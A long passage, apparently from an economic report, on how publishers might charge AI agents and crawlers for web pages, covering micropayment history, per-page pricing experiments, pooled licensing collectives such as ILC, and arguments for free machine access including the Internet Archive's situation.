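Shirky also argued in his 2003 essay that micropayments would fail because so many people give their work away. Before the web, an author could become famous only if many people bought copies. Once authors could publish for themselves at almost no cost, they had to choose between fame and income, and many chose fame. Econlib (2003) quotes his conclusion that free content is what biologists call "an evolutionarily stable strategy". Giving work away attracts readers when nobody else does it, and it still makes sense when everybody does, since anyone who begins to charge loses readers to the rest.

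Rosenthal's account on DSHR's Blog focuses on publishers. Readers disliked both micropayments and advertisements, but publishers chose which to use. Micropayments required readers to open accounts, watch their balances and approve purchases, while advertising required them only to visit the site. Rosenthal considers this a simpler explanation than Shirky's or Odlyzko's, and it fits what Helsingius remembers of the trial in Finland.

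If Rosenthal is right, agents remove the main obstacle to small payments. They don't look at advertisements, so advertising can no longer beat payment by being easier. In this respect, the market for pages differs from the one in which MilliCent failed.

The kinds of authors Shirky described still exist, though. Hobbyists, academics, campaigners, companies that document their own products and governments that publish their own rules all want their pages read, and many would be glad if an agent passed the contents on. Techdirt's *Error 402* (2024) makes the broader point with Flattr, a service whose users paid a fixed monthly sum and clicked a button on pages they liked. Flattr divided each user's money among those pages, so $5 spread over 100 pages gave each one five cents before fees. Users didn't have to decide whether a page was worth its price, because their bill was the same in any case,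 but most of the web still stayed free.

Agents also compare sources much faster than people do. A person might pay at a paywall because looking elsewhere was tedious, but an agent that receives a 402 reply can open the next result immediately. It should pay no more for a page than the value the page adds over the best free alternative. If an article on a new tax rule is worth 10 cents to a task and the tax authority's free guide is worth 8, the agent should pay at most 2 cents for the article. If nothing free covers the subject, it should pay up to 10.

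Machine buyers would therefore pay for exclusive reporting and original data, and very little for articles that restate what other sites have published. Advertisers paid for readers of both. Copyright protects an article's wording but not its facts, so the price of exclusive reporting may collapse as soon as a free site reports the same facts.

### Judging a page before buying it

Buyers can't judge what information is worth until they see it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to buy it. Economists call this the inspection paradox. Szabo discussed the problem for web pages, where a charge for every click would make readers pay before browsing. A preview is either too short to be accurate or long enough to give away much of the content. He suggested that trusted organisations could put their logos on links to good pages, although the logos would reflect widely shared tastes rather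 than each buyer's own.

*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) proposed a solution that only a machine could use. It describes a simulated marketplace in which language-model agents buy and sell information for outside parties. A buyer's agent, given a question and a budget, reads sellers' passages before paying and judges how much each would help. It keeps the passages it buys and forgets the others.

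A language model can forget a passage it has rejected because its working memory is the text that its operator supplies with each request. If the operator leaves the passage out of the next request, the model no longer has access to it. A person who rejected the passage would still remember it.

In these simulations, agents that could inspect passages before buying produced better answers, and so did agents with larger budgets. The experiments also measured how demand responded to price. However, Rahaman and colleagues found biases in the models that led to irrational purchases, and tested ways to reduce them. Models have improved a lot since 2024, so those biases may have faded, but the finding undermines the assumption that machine buyers are rational by default.

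Under pay per access, an agent also pays for pages that turn out not to help. Inspection would fix this by letting the agent read pages before deciding which to buy. If it read 20 one-cent pages and needed only three, it would pay three cents instead of 20, or sellers could charge 6.6 cents a page and the agent would still pay no more than before. This would favor sellers of useful pages over those who rely on promising headlines. Neither Pay Per Crawl nor x402 allows inspection, since both withhold the page until the buyer commits to paying.

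A revised version of the paper appeared at the Conference on Language Modeling as *Redesigning Information Markets in the Era of Language Models*. *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, a post on the forum LessWrong, takes up the idea and describes the underlying problem as buyers being unable to commit to forgetting what they have seen. Agent Communications Vault's notes on *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* compare it with NDAI Agreements, which address the same paradox by contract. None of these is a working market where publishers show paid articles to strangers' agents.

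Sellers can't verify that a buyer has deleted a page its agent read. The model may lose access to the text, but the buyer's servers, which the seller can't inspect, could keep a copy in a log. A contract with a right to audit might deter a large AI company from keeping copies, but it would be useless against an anonymous agent that pays from a digital wallet.

A better safeguard would be to run the inspection somewhere the buyer doesn't control. The agent could read the page on a neutral company's server, or inside a secure processor that produces a signed statement of which program it is running, and send out only its decision to buy or refuse. The seller would then have to trust the server's operator or the chip's maker instead of the buyer. The program would also have to withhold the agent's reasons, since "I declined because the court ruled for the taxpayer" reveals the fact the seller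 was trying to sell.

### Getting buyers and sellers to join together

A payment system is of little use to buyers or sellers until enough of the other group has joined. A reader's comment in Slashdot's *Responses to Clay Shirky on Micropayments* (2003) describes many rival systems, none connected to the others, and says that joining BitPass meant depositing $3. That was twelve times the price of one of McCloud's comics.

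Odlyzko thought that new ways of paying spread slowly unless a powerful party forces the change. American debit cards spread because banks found them profitable and pushed them. Britain, France, Germany and Japan replaced banknotes with coins by withdrawing the notes. The United States issued a new dollar coin in 2000 but kept the dollar bill, and the coin did not circulate widely. He concluded that micropayments would do best as an extra feature of something people already had, such as a mobile phone.

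The new systems follow this advice on the sellers' side. A site that already uses Cloudflare or Amazon's network doesn't have to install a payment system, and x402 is an open protocol, which reduces the problem of incompatible schemes. Lohe and colleagues say more than 25 companies are developing it together.

The buyers' side is less advanced, since Cloudflare has not named a crawler that pays through Pay Per Crawl. The small number of large AI companies could help, because a decision by one company could give millions of users an agent that pays, whereas BitPass had to persuade readers one at a time. But the same concentration means each refusal hurts sellers more, and an AI company that gets most pages for free has little reason to go first. Sellers would need a way to force the change, as the governments did by withdrawing the notes, and the nearest equivalent is to withhold their pages.

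### What to charge

Even with willing buyers, a publisher has to decide what each page is worth to a machine. Most publishers have thousands of pages and no sales records. *Pay-Per-Crawl Pricing for AI* (Archer, Ghili and Haghpanah, 2026) presents the LM Tree, a program that learns prices from whether simulated crawlers buy.

The program begins with a group of articles, such as all of a site's reviews, and offers them at several prices. It records only whether each offer led to a purchase. Some articles sell at high prices and others only at low ones. A language model reads samples of both and proposes a feature that distinguishes them, such as a mention of an expensive graphics card. A second language model checks every article for this feature, and the program divides the group accordingly. It then tries new prices on each part and keeps the division only if the best prices differ. It can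 divide each part again in the same way. After that, pricing an article requires only a lookup.

The test used 8,939 articles from HardwareLuxx, a German technology site. The program learned its prices on 7,210 of them, and Archer and colleagues then applied those prices to the other 1,729. Each article received nine simulated requests. The table compares revenue from the 1,729 articles under four pricing methods.

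| Pricing method | Prices learned | Revenue | Gain over one price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for everything | 5.5 cents | $160 | – |
| Separate prices for news and reviews | 2.8 and 26.3 cents | $179 | 12% |
| Prices for the site's eight editorial categories | 2.8 to 26.3 cents | $189 | 18% |
| LM Tree | 1.9 to 14.8 cents | $264 | 65% |

The LM Tree earned 47% more than separate prices for news and reviews, and 40% more than prices based on the site's own categories. For reviews, it charged 14.8 cents if the text mentioned high-end graphics hardware and 8.1 cents otherwise. For news, it charged 2.3 cents if the article was about something worth at least $1,000 and 1.9 cents otherwise.

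No crawler paid anything in this experiment. HardwareLuxx had never charged one, so Archer and colleagues had to assume what crawlers would pay. They multiplied the number of times AI crawlers had fetched each article for free over 30 days by 0.4 cents, so an article with 25 fetches was worth about 10 cents per request. They chose the multiplier to make the median article worth two cents. The dollar figures are therefore arbitrary. Doubling the multiplier would roughly double every revenue figure in the table and leave the percentages about the same.

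Archer and colleagues defend the assumption with two arguments. The first is that crawlers probably put more effort into pages that are useful to them. The second is that the traffic has the pattern a test of the method requires, because an article's category predicts some of the variation and its text predicts more. The second argument justifies using the data to test a pricing program, but it isn't evidence that an AI company would pay.

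The number of times a page is fetched for free is a doubtful measure of its value to an operator. Since so much crawling goes to pages that haven't changed, a high count may only reflect a frequent schedule. An operator that fetched a page 25 times for free might, if charged, fetch it once and keep the copy. Across HardwareLuxx's archive, Huawei's PetalBot also made about two-thirds of the requests from the five crawlers that Archer and colleagues list. If the same holds for the articles in the experiment, the prices mostly reflect one company's crawling.

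The comparison with simpler pricing has a weakness too. In both news and reviews, each of the LM Tree's prices is lower than the single price that the simpler method learned for the same group. If 26.3 cents had been the best single price for all reviews, the best prices for two kinds of review would normally fall on either side of it. The simpler method therefore probably settled on prices that were too high. The LM Tree tries prices again after every division, so part of its gain may come from searching more thoroughly for the right price, and not from reading the articles.

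In the simulation, a price of 5.5 cents shut out most buyers. Revenue of $160 at that price means about 2,900 purchases from 15,561 requests, so more than four in five requests got nothing. The LM Tree's lower prices brought in more money and would also have served every request that led to a purchase under separate prices for news and reviews, plus others. Better pricing can therefore reduce refusals as well as raise income, at least when buyers behave as these did. The simulated buyers had no free alternative and could not keep a copy, so the simulation leaves out two of the main reasons to doubt that machines will pay.

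Prices could also vary by crawler. On HardwareLuxx, OpenAI's training crawler sent 85% of its requests to short news items, while its search crawler sent 73% to long reviews. The site might therefore charge the search crawler more for a review. Odlyzko argued that sellers would resist anonymous payment because they want to charge different customers different prices. Publishers can do this easily when crawlers must identify themselves.

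### Buying in bulk or going without

An AI company can negotiate one fee for a whole archive, as Google reportedly did with Reddit for $60 million, instead of buying pages one at a time. This avoids metering, per-page decisions and unpredictable bills. Elsevier preferred to sell this way, and Odlyzko expected most sellers to do the same, partly because they usually earn more from a bundle than from selling its parts separately.

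Archer and colleagues reply that such deals suit large publishers but don't reach the thousands of small ones. At the values they assume, one copy of each of the study's 8,939 HardwareLuxx articles, published over nearly seven years, would cost about $320 in total. A lawyer could charge more than that to read the contract, so of the two arrangements, only an automatic charge per page could work for a sale this small.

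But such a small sum also suggests that an AI company would lose little by refusing to pay. If HardwareLuxx withheld its review of a graphics card, an agent would probably find another. A single site can charge a good price only if its pages are hard to replace, and few sites' pages are. Many sites that withheld their pages together would be much harder to do without.

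## The case for pooled licences

If ten sites review the same graphics card equally well, none of them can charge an AI company much, because the company can read the other nine. Suppose the company values all ten reviews at $1,000 a month and any nine at $990. A site that sells alone is bargaining over the $10 its review adds, but if the ten sell together, they are bargaining over the full $1,000.

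Publishers sell a pooled licence through a collective, an organisation that collects the fee and divides it among them. The model comes from music, where two American societies, ASCAP (founded in 1914) and BMI (1939), sell radio stations and bars the right to play any song in their catalogues and pass the money on to songwriters and music publishers.

### Fewer contracts, and no charge for the next page

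If 3,000 publishers each signed a separate contract with each of ten AI companies, they would sign 30,000 contracts. If every publisher and company instead signed once with a collective, there would be 3,010. John Boyden of RSL, a licensing project for the web, said in a webinar that an AI company could make one deal instead of 100,000 (Veseling, 2026, *RSL's AI-use compensation plan for news*).

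Small publishers gain most from pooled licences, since a contract costs about as much to negotiate for a hobbyist's site as for a national newspaper. Madhav Chinnappa, who spent more than a decade at Google, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI appears to sign one deal per country, usually with the largest publisher. The music publisher Pincus likewise told the US Senate's judiciary committee that many independent publishers can't afford to negotiate with everyone who might play their songs.

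Technology that makes licensing cheaper could weaken this argument. The economist Ruth Towse discusses the prediction that digital tools would cut licensing costs and so lead rights holders to sell separately. Pay Per Crawl is such a tool, because it lets a small site set a price without a lawyer. If bargaining costs were the only obstacle to selling separately, automatic charges might be enough.

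A blanket licence also lets an agent check another source for only the cost of the computing, whereas under pay per access every extra page adds to the bill. The operator has no reason to keep using an old copy to avoid a fee, and its bill is more predictable.

### Why a bundle can earn more than its parts

Yannis Bakos and Erik Brynjolfsson explained in *Bundling Information Goods* (1999) why a seller may earn more from selling a large collection at one price than from selling the items separately. Suppose one buyer values article A at 3 cents and article B at 1 cent, and another values A at 1 cent and B at 3 cents. The best separate price for each article is 3 cents, so each buyer takes one article and the seller earns 6 cents. If the seller offers only the pair, for 4 cents, both buyers accept, so the seller earns 8 cents and each buyer gets both articles.

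This works because the buyers value each article differently but place the same value on the pair. In a large bundle, high and low values tend to cancel out. In the earlier example, an article's value to readers was spread evenly between zero and 20 cents, and the best single price, 10 cents, collected half of the total value. A hundred such articles are worth $10 to the average reader. If a reader's interest in one article is unrelated to their interest in the others, most readers' totals will be close to $10. At $9 for the hundred, about 96% of readers would buy, and the seller would collect about $8.60 per reader, compared with $5 from selling the articles separately. Bakos and Brynjolfsson proved that, as such a bundle grows, income per article approaches the article's average value and the share of readers who don't buy approaches zero.

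The result depends on its assumptions, as small changes to the two-buyer example show. Profits are in cents.

| Situation | First buyer's values for A and B | Second buyer's values for A and B | Best profit, separate prices | Best profit, bundle only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite tastes | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 6 | 8 |
| One buyer values everything more | 3 and 3 | 1 and 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Opposite tastes, and each copy costs 2 cents to deliver | 3 and 1 | 1 and 3 | 2 | 0 |
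| Opposite tastes, and the second buyer is ten times larger | 3 and 1 | 10 and 30 | 40 | 40 |

Delivery costs rarely matter for web pages, but differences in size between buyers matter a great deal when the buyers are AI companies. In the last row, the best bundle price is 40 cents, which shuts out the smaller buyer. A fee proportional to each buyer's size would collect 40 cents from the larger buyer and 4 cents from the smaller, and both would get both articles.

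Bakos and Brynjolfsson also assumed that the seller sets a price and many buyers accept or refuse it. But a few AI companies do much of the reading on the web, and they negotiate. A collective's income from these companies will depend at least as much on what they would lose by walking away from a deal as on the gains from bundling.

### The Internet Licensing Collective

The most ambitious attempt to build such a pool for the web began in September 2025 under the name Really Simple Licensing, or RSL. It started with a file format that lets crawlers read a site's licence terms. According to RSL Collective's *The RSL 1.0 Standard*, which it submitted to a House of Lords inquiry in January 2026, a site can allow ordinary search while refusing training or AI summaries. It can also set different terms for commercial and educational users, or for different countries. Robots.txt makes none of these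 distinctions, but crawlers can ignore an RSL file just as they can ignore robots.txt.

A site that publishes an RSL file can also join the collective, which sells AI companies a blanket licence to its members' pages. The collective renamed itself the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC) and formally launched on 12 November 2026. The Japanese trade journalist 久遠 (2026) reports in *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* that membership is free, that members choose which licences to join, and that they may keep or make their own deals. ILC is a non-profit and plans to spend no more than 10% of the money it collects on running costs.

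*The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes ILC's launch statement, in which ILC counts more than 3,000 "media brands, content owners and publishing platforms" as members. One company can own dozens of brands, so the number of independent sellers is probably smaller. ILC's earlier figures were also imprecise. The Lords submission put the number of organisations supporting the file format at 1,500, including technology companies and standards bodies, while the Reuters Institute reported about 1,500 media members of the collective.

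### What Yahoo agreed to pay for

ILC's first customer is Yahoo, which will pay for content in Scout, its AI answer engine (Axios, *Yahoo launches AI answer engine, Scout*, 2026). Yahoo pays a blanket fee that depends on what ILC calls "demand-side revenue", which appears to mean the income from the AI product. Doug Leeds, a co-founder of ILC, told Guaglione that the percentage rises with revenue so that new companies can afford to join. Leeds declined to say how much Yahoo pays, and Yahoo declined to be interviewed, so publishers cannot work out from the public terms what membership is worth.

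Each publisher's share of the fee depends mainly on how an answer uses its content and whether the answer credits the publisher. The model might, for example, retrieve a page, check a fact against it or display part of it. In Guaglione's example, a fact-check might earn less than an answer that shows detailed election results and credits the Associated Press.

The division might work as follows, using invented numbers. Suppose Yahoo paid $100,000 for a month and ILC kept 10%. Scout displayed and credited members' content 500,000 times, with a weight of 1, and used it for 500,000 silent checks, with a weight of 0.2. Members would share the remaining $90,000 over 600,000 weighted units, earning 15 cents for each displayed use and 3 cents for each check. Pages that Scout opened but did not use would not affect anyone's bill or income.

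The agreement is weak evidence that other AI companies will join. Yahoo helped develop the RSL format, and the RSL Collective lists a Yahoo employee, Stephane Koenig, on the committee that directs it. Veseling also lists Yahoo among the publishers that RSL represents. If Yahoo takes a publisher's share, it will get back some of its fee whenever Scout relies on Yahoo's own pages. The companies that matter most to ILC's plans have no such stake in its success.

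### The estimate of 15% to 35%

On the day ILC launched, Mather Economics, which analyses data for publishers, released an estimate of what collective licensing could bring in. Guaglione reports the figure as 15% to 35% of AI companies' revenue. Mather thinks this market could overtake American display advertising within three years. 久遠 describes the estimate as Mather's own analysis, but Mather serves publishers, and the estimate gives them a high starting figure for negotiations.

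Mather started from the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and applied an economic model that includes scaling laws, which describe how an AI model's performance changes with the amount of data and computing used to train it. Scaling laws can help estimate how much worse a model would be with less text, and so what the text contributed. But they don't measure the value of a page that an agent opens today to answer a question, which is the use Yahoo is paying for.

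The share also depends on whose text is missing. If ILC's members supplied a tenth of the value that Mather attributes to content, the same reasoning would give them 1.5% to 3.5% of revenue. The value of an input is only an upper limit on its price, and free pages keep the price of publishers' work below that limit.

### Other ways to sell together

Some publishers cooperate without pooling their licences. The Guardian, the Financial Times, the Telegraph, the BBC and Sky News launched SPUR, the Standards for Publisher Usage Rights coalition, in February 2026. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that more than 40 members joined in October, including The New York Times and The Economist. SPUR is writing technical standards and a licensing framework that its members can use in their own negotiations. This may save members some legal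 work, but SPUR doesn't sell licences, so a small publisher still has to negotiate with each AI company alone.

The News/Media Alliance, which represents about 2,200 American news publishers, made a collective deal with the AI start-up Bria in March 2026. According to The Human2AI's *Publishers launch collective AI content licensing deal with Bria* (2026), Bria licenses the articles of publishers that opt in to banks, law firms and healthcare companies for their internal AI tools. Bria and the publishers split the revenue equally, and each publisher's share depends on which of its articles contributed to the tools' answers. Selling businesses access for a specific purpose may prove easier than charging for a public chatbot's access, since the chatbot could use free pages instead.

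Digiday reports that one older collective that licenses text already pays publishers more than £50 million a year, though its representative said there was no way yet to calculate what AI would add. In Britain, Publishers' Licensing Services is developing a scheme to include smaller publishers in AI licensing, according to Newstex's *Making AI licensing work for publishers of all sizes*.

### Where the comparison with music breaks down

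A radio station plays songs in public, where anyone can count them, but ILC, like the pay-per-use schemes, has to rely on records that the buyer supplies or lets it inspect to divide the money. Leeds also concedes that songs are easier to compare: "a song is a song is a song, and content is very different."

People can game even a simple count of uses. In 2024, American prosecutors charged a musician, Michael Smith, with collecting more than $10 million in royalties by having bots stream hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs. A publisher could try something similar by mass-producing pages written to appeal to Scout's retrieval system. In the example above, a member that gained 150,000 units this way would take $18,000 of the $90,000, and the income from a genuine displayed use would fall from 15 cents to 12. Yahoo would have little financial reason to stop it, because its bill would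 stay at $100,000. Under pay per use, the buyer pays for each worthless page and so has a motive to exclude it. A pool therefore needs its own inspectors, and their cost comes out of members' income.

American law also gives ASCAP and BMI an advantage over ILC. A bar that plays their songs generally needs a licence, whereas AI companies dispute that they need one to read web pages or train on them. In November 2025, Digiday reported that AI companies had yet to comply with the RSL format, and that Leeds was leaving enforcement to network companies, lawsuits and governments.

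Competition law also constrains pooled licensing. In the graphics-card example, ten competing sites might collect $10 each, or $100 in total, but close to $1,000 if they set one price together. Publishers can reply that $100 may not pay for ten good reviews, but competitors that agree to raise prices look like a cartel whatever their reasons. The objection is weaker when an agent needs several sources at once, such as a court ruling, the statute and an expert's commentary. Separate owners would each be tempted to charge as much as they could, and the combined price might discourage the purchase. A single seller would take this into account and might charge less for all three.

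ASCAP and BMI have faced this problem since 1941, when they accepted consent decrees, settlements with the Justice Department that limit how they may sell licences. If a music user and a society can't agree on a fee, a federal judge sets it. Pincus complained to the Senate that the decrees hurt his business. In 1979, the Supreme Court ruled in a case brought by the broadcaster CBS that a blanket licence was not automatically illegal price-fixing. One reason was that songwriters could still sell rights individually, as ILC's members can.

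That freedom may make a pool safer in court, but it also makes the pool easier to break up. Suppose ten reviews of a graphics card are worth $1,000 together to an AI company, but any one alone is worth $900, since it answers most questions about the card. If a pool of the ten publishers earned the full $1,000, each would get $100. The company could instead offer one of them $200 to sell separately, and the other nine would then have only $100 of extra value left to sell. So a pool helps most when its members' pages are close substitutes, which is also when a buyer can most cheaply persuade one of them to leave. A pool with varied members is somewhat protected, because an agent that answers questions about everything can't replace 3,000 sites with one. But large publishers keep making their own deals. On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after ILC's launch, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing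 deal with Meta* (Davies, 2026) reported that the magazine group had signed a multi-year agreement.

### When AI companies decline to join

Danish publishers negotiate with technology companies as a group. The Danish Press Publications Collective Management Organisation, founded in 2021, represents almost all of the country's news industry, including the public broadcaster. It has interim agreements with Google, Bing and three smaller search engines for the snippets they show in results, although it still disagrees with Google about the price. It has no deal with OpenAI. Its chief executive, Karen Rønde, told the Reuters Institute that OpenAI and Google don't dispute having trained on Danish articles, but "they will not pay for it". The collective announced a lawsuit against OpenAI in February 2026.

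By staying united, Danish publishers prevented OpenAI from signing only the largest newspaper, but so far this has also left all of them without an OpenAI deal, while some publishers elsewhere in Europe have one. A small country's press can withhold only a small part of what a global company reads. A larger pool would have more leverage, but the International Center for Law & Economics, an American research centre, points out that some owners will always stay outside a voluntary collective. An AI company would then pay the pool and still face claims from those owners. An article on ProMarket argues that licensing cannot supply text on the scale that training requires. This objection is weaker for agents, which need only a few good pages at a time.

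Governments could make pooled licences harder to refuse. In Britain, *Revealed* (2026), by the think tank IPPR, calls for compulsory fair payment through collective deals that include a wide range of publishers. In the United States, the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act would have let news publishers bargain jointly with technology platforms. The economist Singer told a Senate committee that, under an expanded version, if negotiations failed, each side would name a price and arbitrators would have to choose one of the two. This discourages extreme demands because arbitrators are likely to reject them.

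Under a statutory licence, the law permits the use and requires payment, and rights holders cannot refuse. In December 2025, a committee appointed by the Indian government proposed one for AI training. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and a central body would collect and distribute royalties. The proposal would cover every site without requiring a contract, including sites too small to join a licensing pool, but it concerns training and would not settle what is owed when an agent opens a page.

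The authorities would also have to choose the fee. The European Parliament's *The economics of copyright and AI* (2025) examines how far a government could miss the best fee before a different policy became preferable. A fee set too low would continue the publishers' present problem and make it legally binding. A fee set too high would burden AI developers, who could not turn to a cheaper seller. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a warning from competition experts that a single mandatory pool could become a monopoly.

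Some scholars favour a levy on AI companies, with the proceeds distributed by a public or collective body, much like the levies many European countries charge makers of copying equipment. Their argument is about who gets the money. Under Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, owners can reserve their works from data mining and then sell licences. Rijo (2026), in *AI licensing fees may bypass creators, University of Amsterdam paper argues*, describes the Amsterdam paper's objection that these fees go to rights holders, who are often not the authors. A collective of publishers has the same limitation, because it can pay a newspaper its share, but the reporter's contract determines whether the reporter receives any of it.

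## The case for letting machines read for free

Per-page prices and pooled licences are both based on the idea that machines should pay to read. Several organisations that defended open access to the web long before AI agents existed reject that idea or accept it only with conditions. They include the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group; the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that preserves old web pages; and Common Crawl, which crawls the web and gives the copies away. They argue that nobody owns facts, that a machine reading for a person is much like the person reading, that charging for access favours the richest AI companies, and that barriers against those companies also stop archives and researchers.

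### Facts and the pages that contain them

In its submission to a British government consultation on copyright, Common Crawl argued that AI models extract things copyright doesn't cover, such as syntax and basic facts. It accepted that copyright applies when a tool gives the public a protected work, for example by reproducing a whole book. But it argued that the law has never regulated reading itself, and that a right to read should include a right to analyse text by machine.

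The argument that nobody owns facts applies even better to agents than to training. An agent that reads five articles about a lawsuit and reports who won passes on only facts. But a newspaper has no obvious duty to send out the page that contains those facts. It runs its own server and can refuse a request, whatever courts decide about copying. Supporters of free access therefore need another reason why sites should serve machines.

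Rich Skrenta, who runs Common Crawl, defended free access for machines by telling The Atlantic, "The robots are people too." PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections* quotes him and relays the magazine's finding that Common Crawl's archives contain millions of articles from publications such as The Economist and The New York Times. Skrenta (2025), in *Setting the Record Straight*, called several of the magazine's claims false, and Common Crawl maintains that it doesn't bypass paywalls. Both accounts could be partly true, because some paywalls send the whole article and rely on code in the browser to hide it, so a crawler that never runs the code receives the full text.

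Digital Content Next, a trade body for American publishers, has since demanded that Common Crawl stop collecting its members' protected articles and delete those it holds (Tobitt, 2026, *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*). A person who opened one of these articles in a browser would have met the paywall, so if robots are to count as people, they shouldn't get more access than people do.

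### An agent in its user's place

Bandara and colleagues propose a rule that an agent should get the same access as its user, "no more, no less", and owe the publisher what the user would owe. An agent could then read any page that is free to everyone, and a subscriber's agent could read pages that require the subscription. The rule doesn't cover training or services that supply content to millions of people, because no individual reader does anything comparable.

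Each request would carry labels that identify the agent, the kind of user it represents and its purpose. A subscriber's agent would also send a delegation token, a credential derived from the subscriber's login. The token would specify what the subscription covers, which agent may use it, for what purposes, and when it expires. Agents without a subscription would get a free daily allowance (100,000 tokens per publisher in Bandara and colleagues' example), and heavy commercial users would have to pay.

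If a subscriber to a financial newspaper asks an agent what an article says about a merger, a separate charge for the agent would bill the same reader twice. The newspaper does lose something, since the subscriber doesn't see the advertisements or other headlines and may eventually cancel. But it can set the price and terms of a subscription to allow for that, so free access for the agent works well here.

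Giving an agent the same obligations as the reader it acts for works less well if the article is free and advertising pays for it. An anonymous reader owes nothing, so the agent owes nothing either, and the publisher loses the advertising income that the reader's visit would have brought. Bandara and colleagues suggest that publishers could attach advertisements to the text they send, for the agent's app to show the user, but they concede that AI companies have little incentive to display them.

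An agent that reads 500 pages of 2,000 tokens each for one report reads a million tokens in total. If the pages are spread evenly over 100 sites, it reads 10,000 tokens from each, well within each site's free daily allowance. If they all come from one trade journal, they use up ten days' allowance, so the agent must wait or pay. A charge of one cent per page would come to $5 in both cases. The allowance protects a single site from a heavy load while still letting the agent consult many sources.

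At five minutes a page, a person would need almost 42 hours to read all 500 pages, and would probably stop after a few dozen. The rule doesn't specify whether what the agent owes should depend on the pages the user was entitled to read, which is all of them, or on the few they would have read. The allowance is also hard to enforce. If users are anonymous, a site can't distinguish a thousand people who each send an agent once from one company that sends a thousand requests. A permanent identifier for each user would solve this but would let sites track what people's agents read.

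If a start-up has an agent collect 50,000 hotel descriptions and sells the results as a travel guide, Bandara and colleagues would make it pay, since a person could not legally copy pages in bulk for resale either. But the site learns the agent's purpose only from the agent's own label, which no signature can verify. Someone who commissions a 500-page report for private use today could also sell it to a thousand clients next month.

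The exception for services with many users also covers much more than the start-up. It applies to a large AI company that stores a page it fetched for one person and reuses it for the next. For such services, Bandara and colleagues propose a collective payment scheme modelled on music streaming. Agents that fetch a page, use it once and discard it would then read for free, while the big answer engines that keep copies would pay into something like a pooled licence.

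### Who can afford a toll

EFF objects to Internet Engineering Task Force proposals that would help sites identify crawlers cryptographically, including Web Bot Auth, which Pay Per Crawl relies on. It accepts that sites need protection from bots that overload them, but worries that sites could use this identification to admit only bots on an approved list and demand payment from the rest, which would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that can't pay.

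The worry that charging for pages favors large companies is most justified for indexes and research datasets. Buying a billion pages for an index at a tenth of a cent each costs $1 million. That is one cent per user for a company with 100 million users, and $100 per user for a company with 10,000. The disadvantage for small companies mostly disappears when an agent buys pages only as its users need them, because a company with few users then buys few pages.

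Publishers that don't charge AI agents may block them instead of letting them read for free. In May 2026, Dow Jones, which owns The Wall Street Journal, changed its robots.txt files to disallow every bot it hadn't approved. Deck (2026), in *The Wall Street Journal joins a growing list of publishers disallowing bots*, reports that the Journal's list has more than 60 approved bots. Three belong to OpenAI, which has a licensing deal worth more than $250 million with Dow Jones's parent company. No academic or start-up could buy a place on such a list for a few dollars. A posted price favours rich companies more than an open web does, but it gives poorer buyers a chance that private deals don't.

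Only about 2% of 1,000 leading English-language publishers' sites disallow all bots by default in their robots.txt files, according to an analysis Deck cites. Some publishers use stronger methods than robots.txt. People Inc., a magazine publisher, began refusing bots by default in early 2026, which raised the number of different bots it blocked from 2,000 to more than 30,000.

### What happened to the Internet Archive

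The best-documented side effect is that news sites are limiting access by the Internet Archive, whose Wayback Machine holds more than a trillion saved web pages. In January 2026, Nieman Lab, a Harvard-based publication about journalism, checked the robots.txt files of 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. USA Today Co. alone owned about 80% of the sites in January's count. By May the total was 382, including 342 local news sites (Deck and Tameez, 2026, *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*). Deck and Tameez also checked more sites by hand and added a crawler to their list, so the increase of 141 is an imperfect measure of growth.

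Some of these entries may not stop anything. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) cites a separate count of 23 major news sites that block the crawler ia_archiverbot, but Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine doesn't use it. Other publishers have taken more effective measures. The New York Times uses technical blocks that go beyond robots.txt, according to EFF's *Blocking Internet Archive Won't Stop AI* (2026). The Guardian lets the Archive crawl its site but removes its articles from the Archive's data service and filters them out of the Wayback Machine's public pages.

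The publishers fear that AI companies will take articles from the Archive that they can't take from the original sites. MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard* quotes a New York Times spokesperson complaining of "unfettered access to Times content". No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that AI companies have done this, and Internet Archive's *FAQ Publishers Blocking the Wayback Machine* calls the fear unfounded. That claim is too strong, because copying articles from the Archive would leave no trace in the newspaper's own logs. The Archive's better answer is that it limits the rate of requests, restricts bulk downloads and watches for scraping.

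The harm to the historical record is easier to see. The Internet Archive cites Pew's finding that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later, and its own analysis suggests that the Wayback Machine has saved about 15% of the pages that vanished. Wikipedia links to more than 2.6 million news articles in the Wayback Machine. The editor of The Monroe Gazette, a newsletter covering a part of New York State with little local news, relies on the Archive for stories from newspapers that have closed. If the Archive doesn't save a page before it disappears, the page may be impossible to recover, whereas a publisher that wins a lawsuit can still collect money for past copying.

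Requests in robots.txt also tend to stop the wrong crawlers, because archives and universities usually obey them while a company determined to take the text can ignore them. A site that admits only approved bots shuts out any new research project its operators don't know about. EFF warns that the same controls could block accessibility tools for disabled people, but it gives no example, so the evidence for that harm is much weaker than the evidence for harm to archives.

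### Charging on conditions

Creative Commons, which writes the free licences that Wikipedia and many other sites use, shares these worries but does not oppose charges altogether. In *Where CC Stands on Pay-to-Crawl* (December 2025), it accepted that charges could keep pages public that might otherwise move behind stricter paywalls. It set seven conditions, which current systems meet unevenly.

| Condition | Current practice |
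|---|---|
| Charging is never a default | Owners choose whether to charge, but Cloudflare blocks agents by default on new sites' pages with advertisements |
| Terms can vary by user and purpose | Pay Per Crawl varies them by crawler, and RSL files by purpose and type of user |
| Sites can slow machines as well as block them | Pay Per Crawl offers a choice of admitting, charging or blocking |
| Researchers, archives and lawful uses keep their access | Each site's owner decides |
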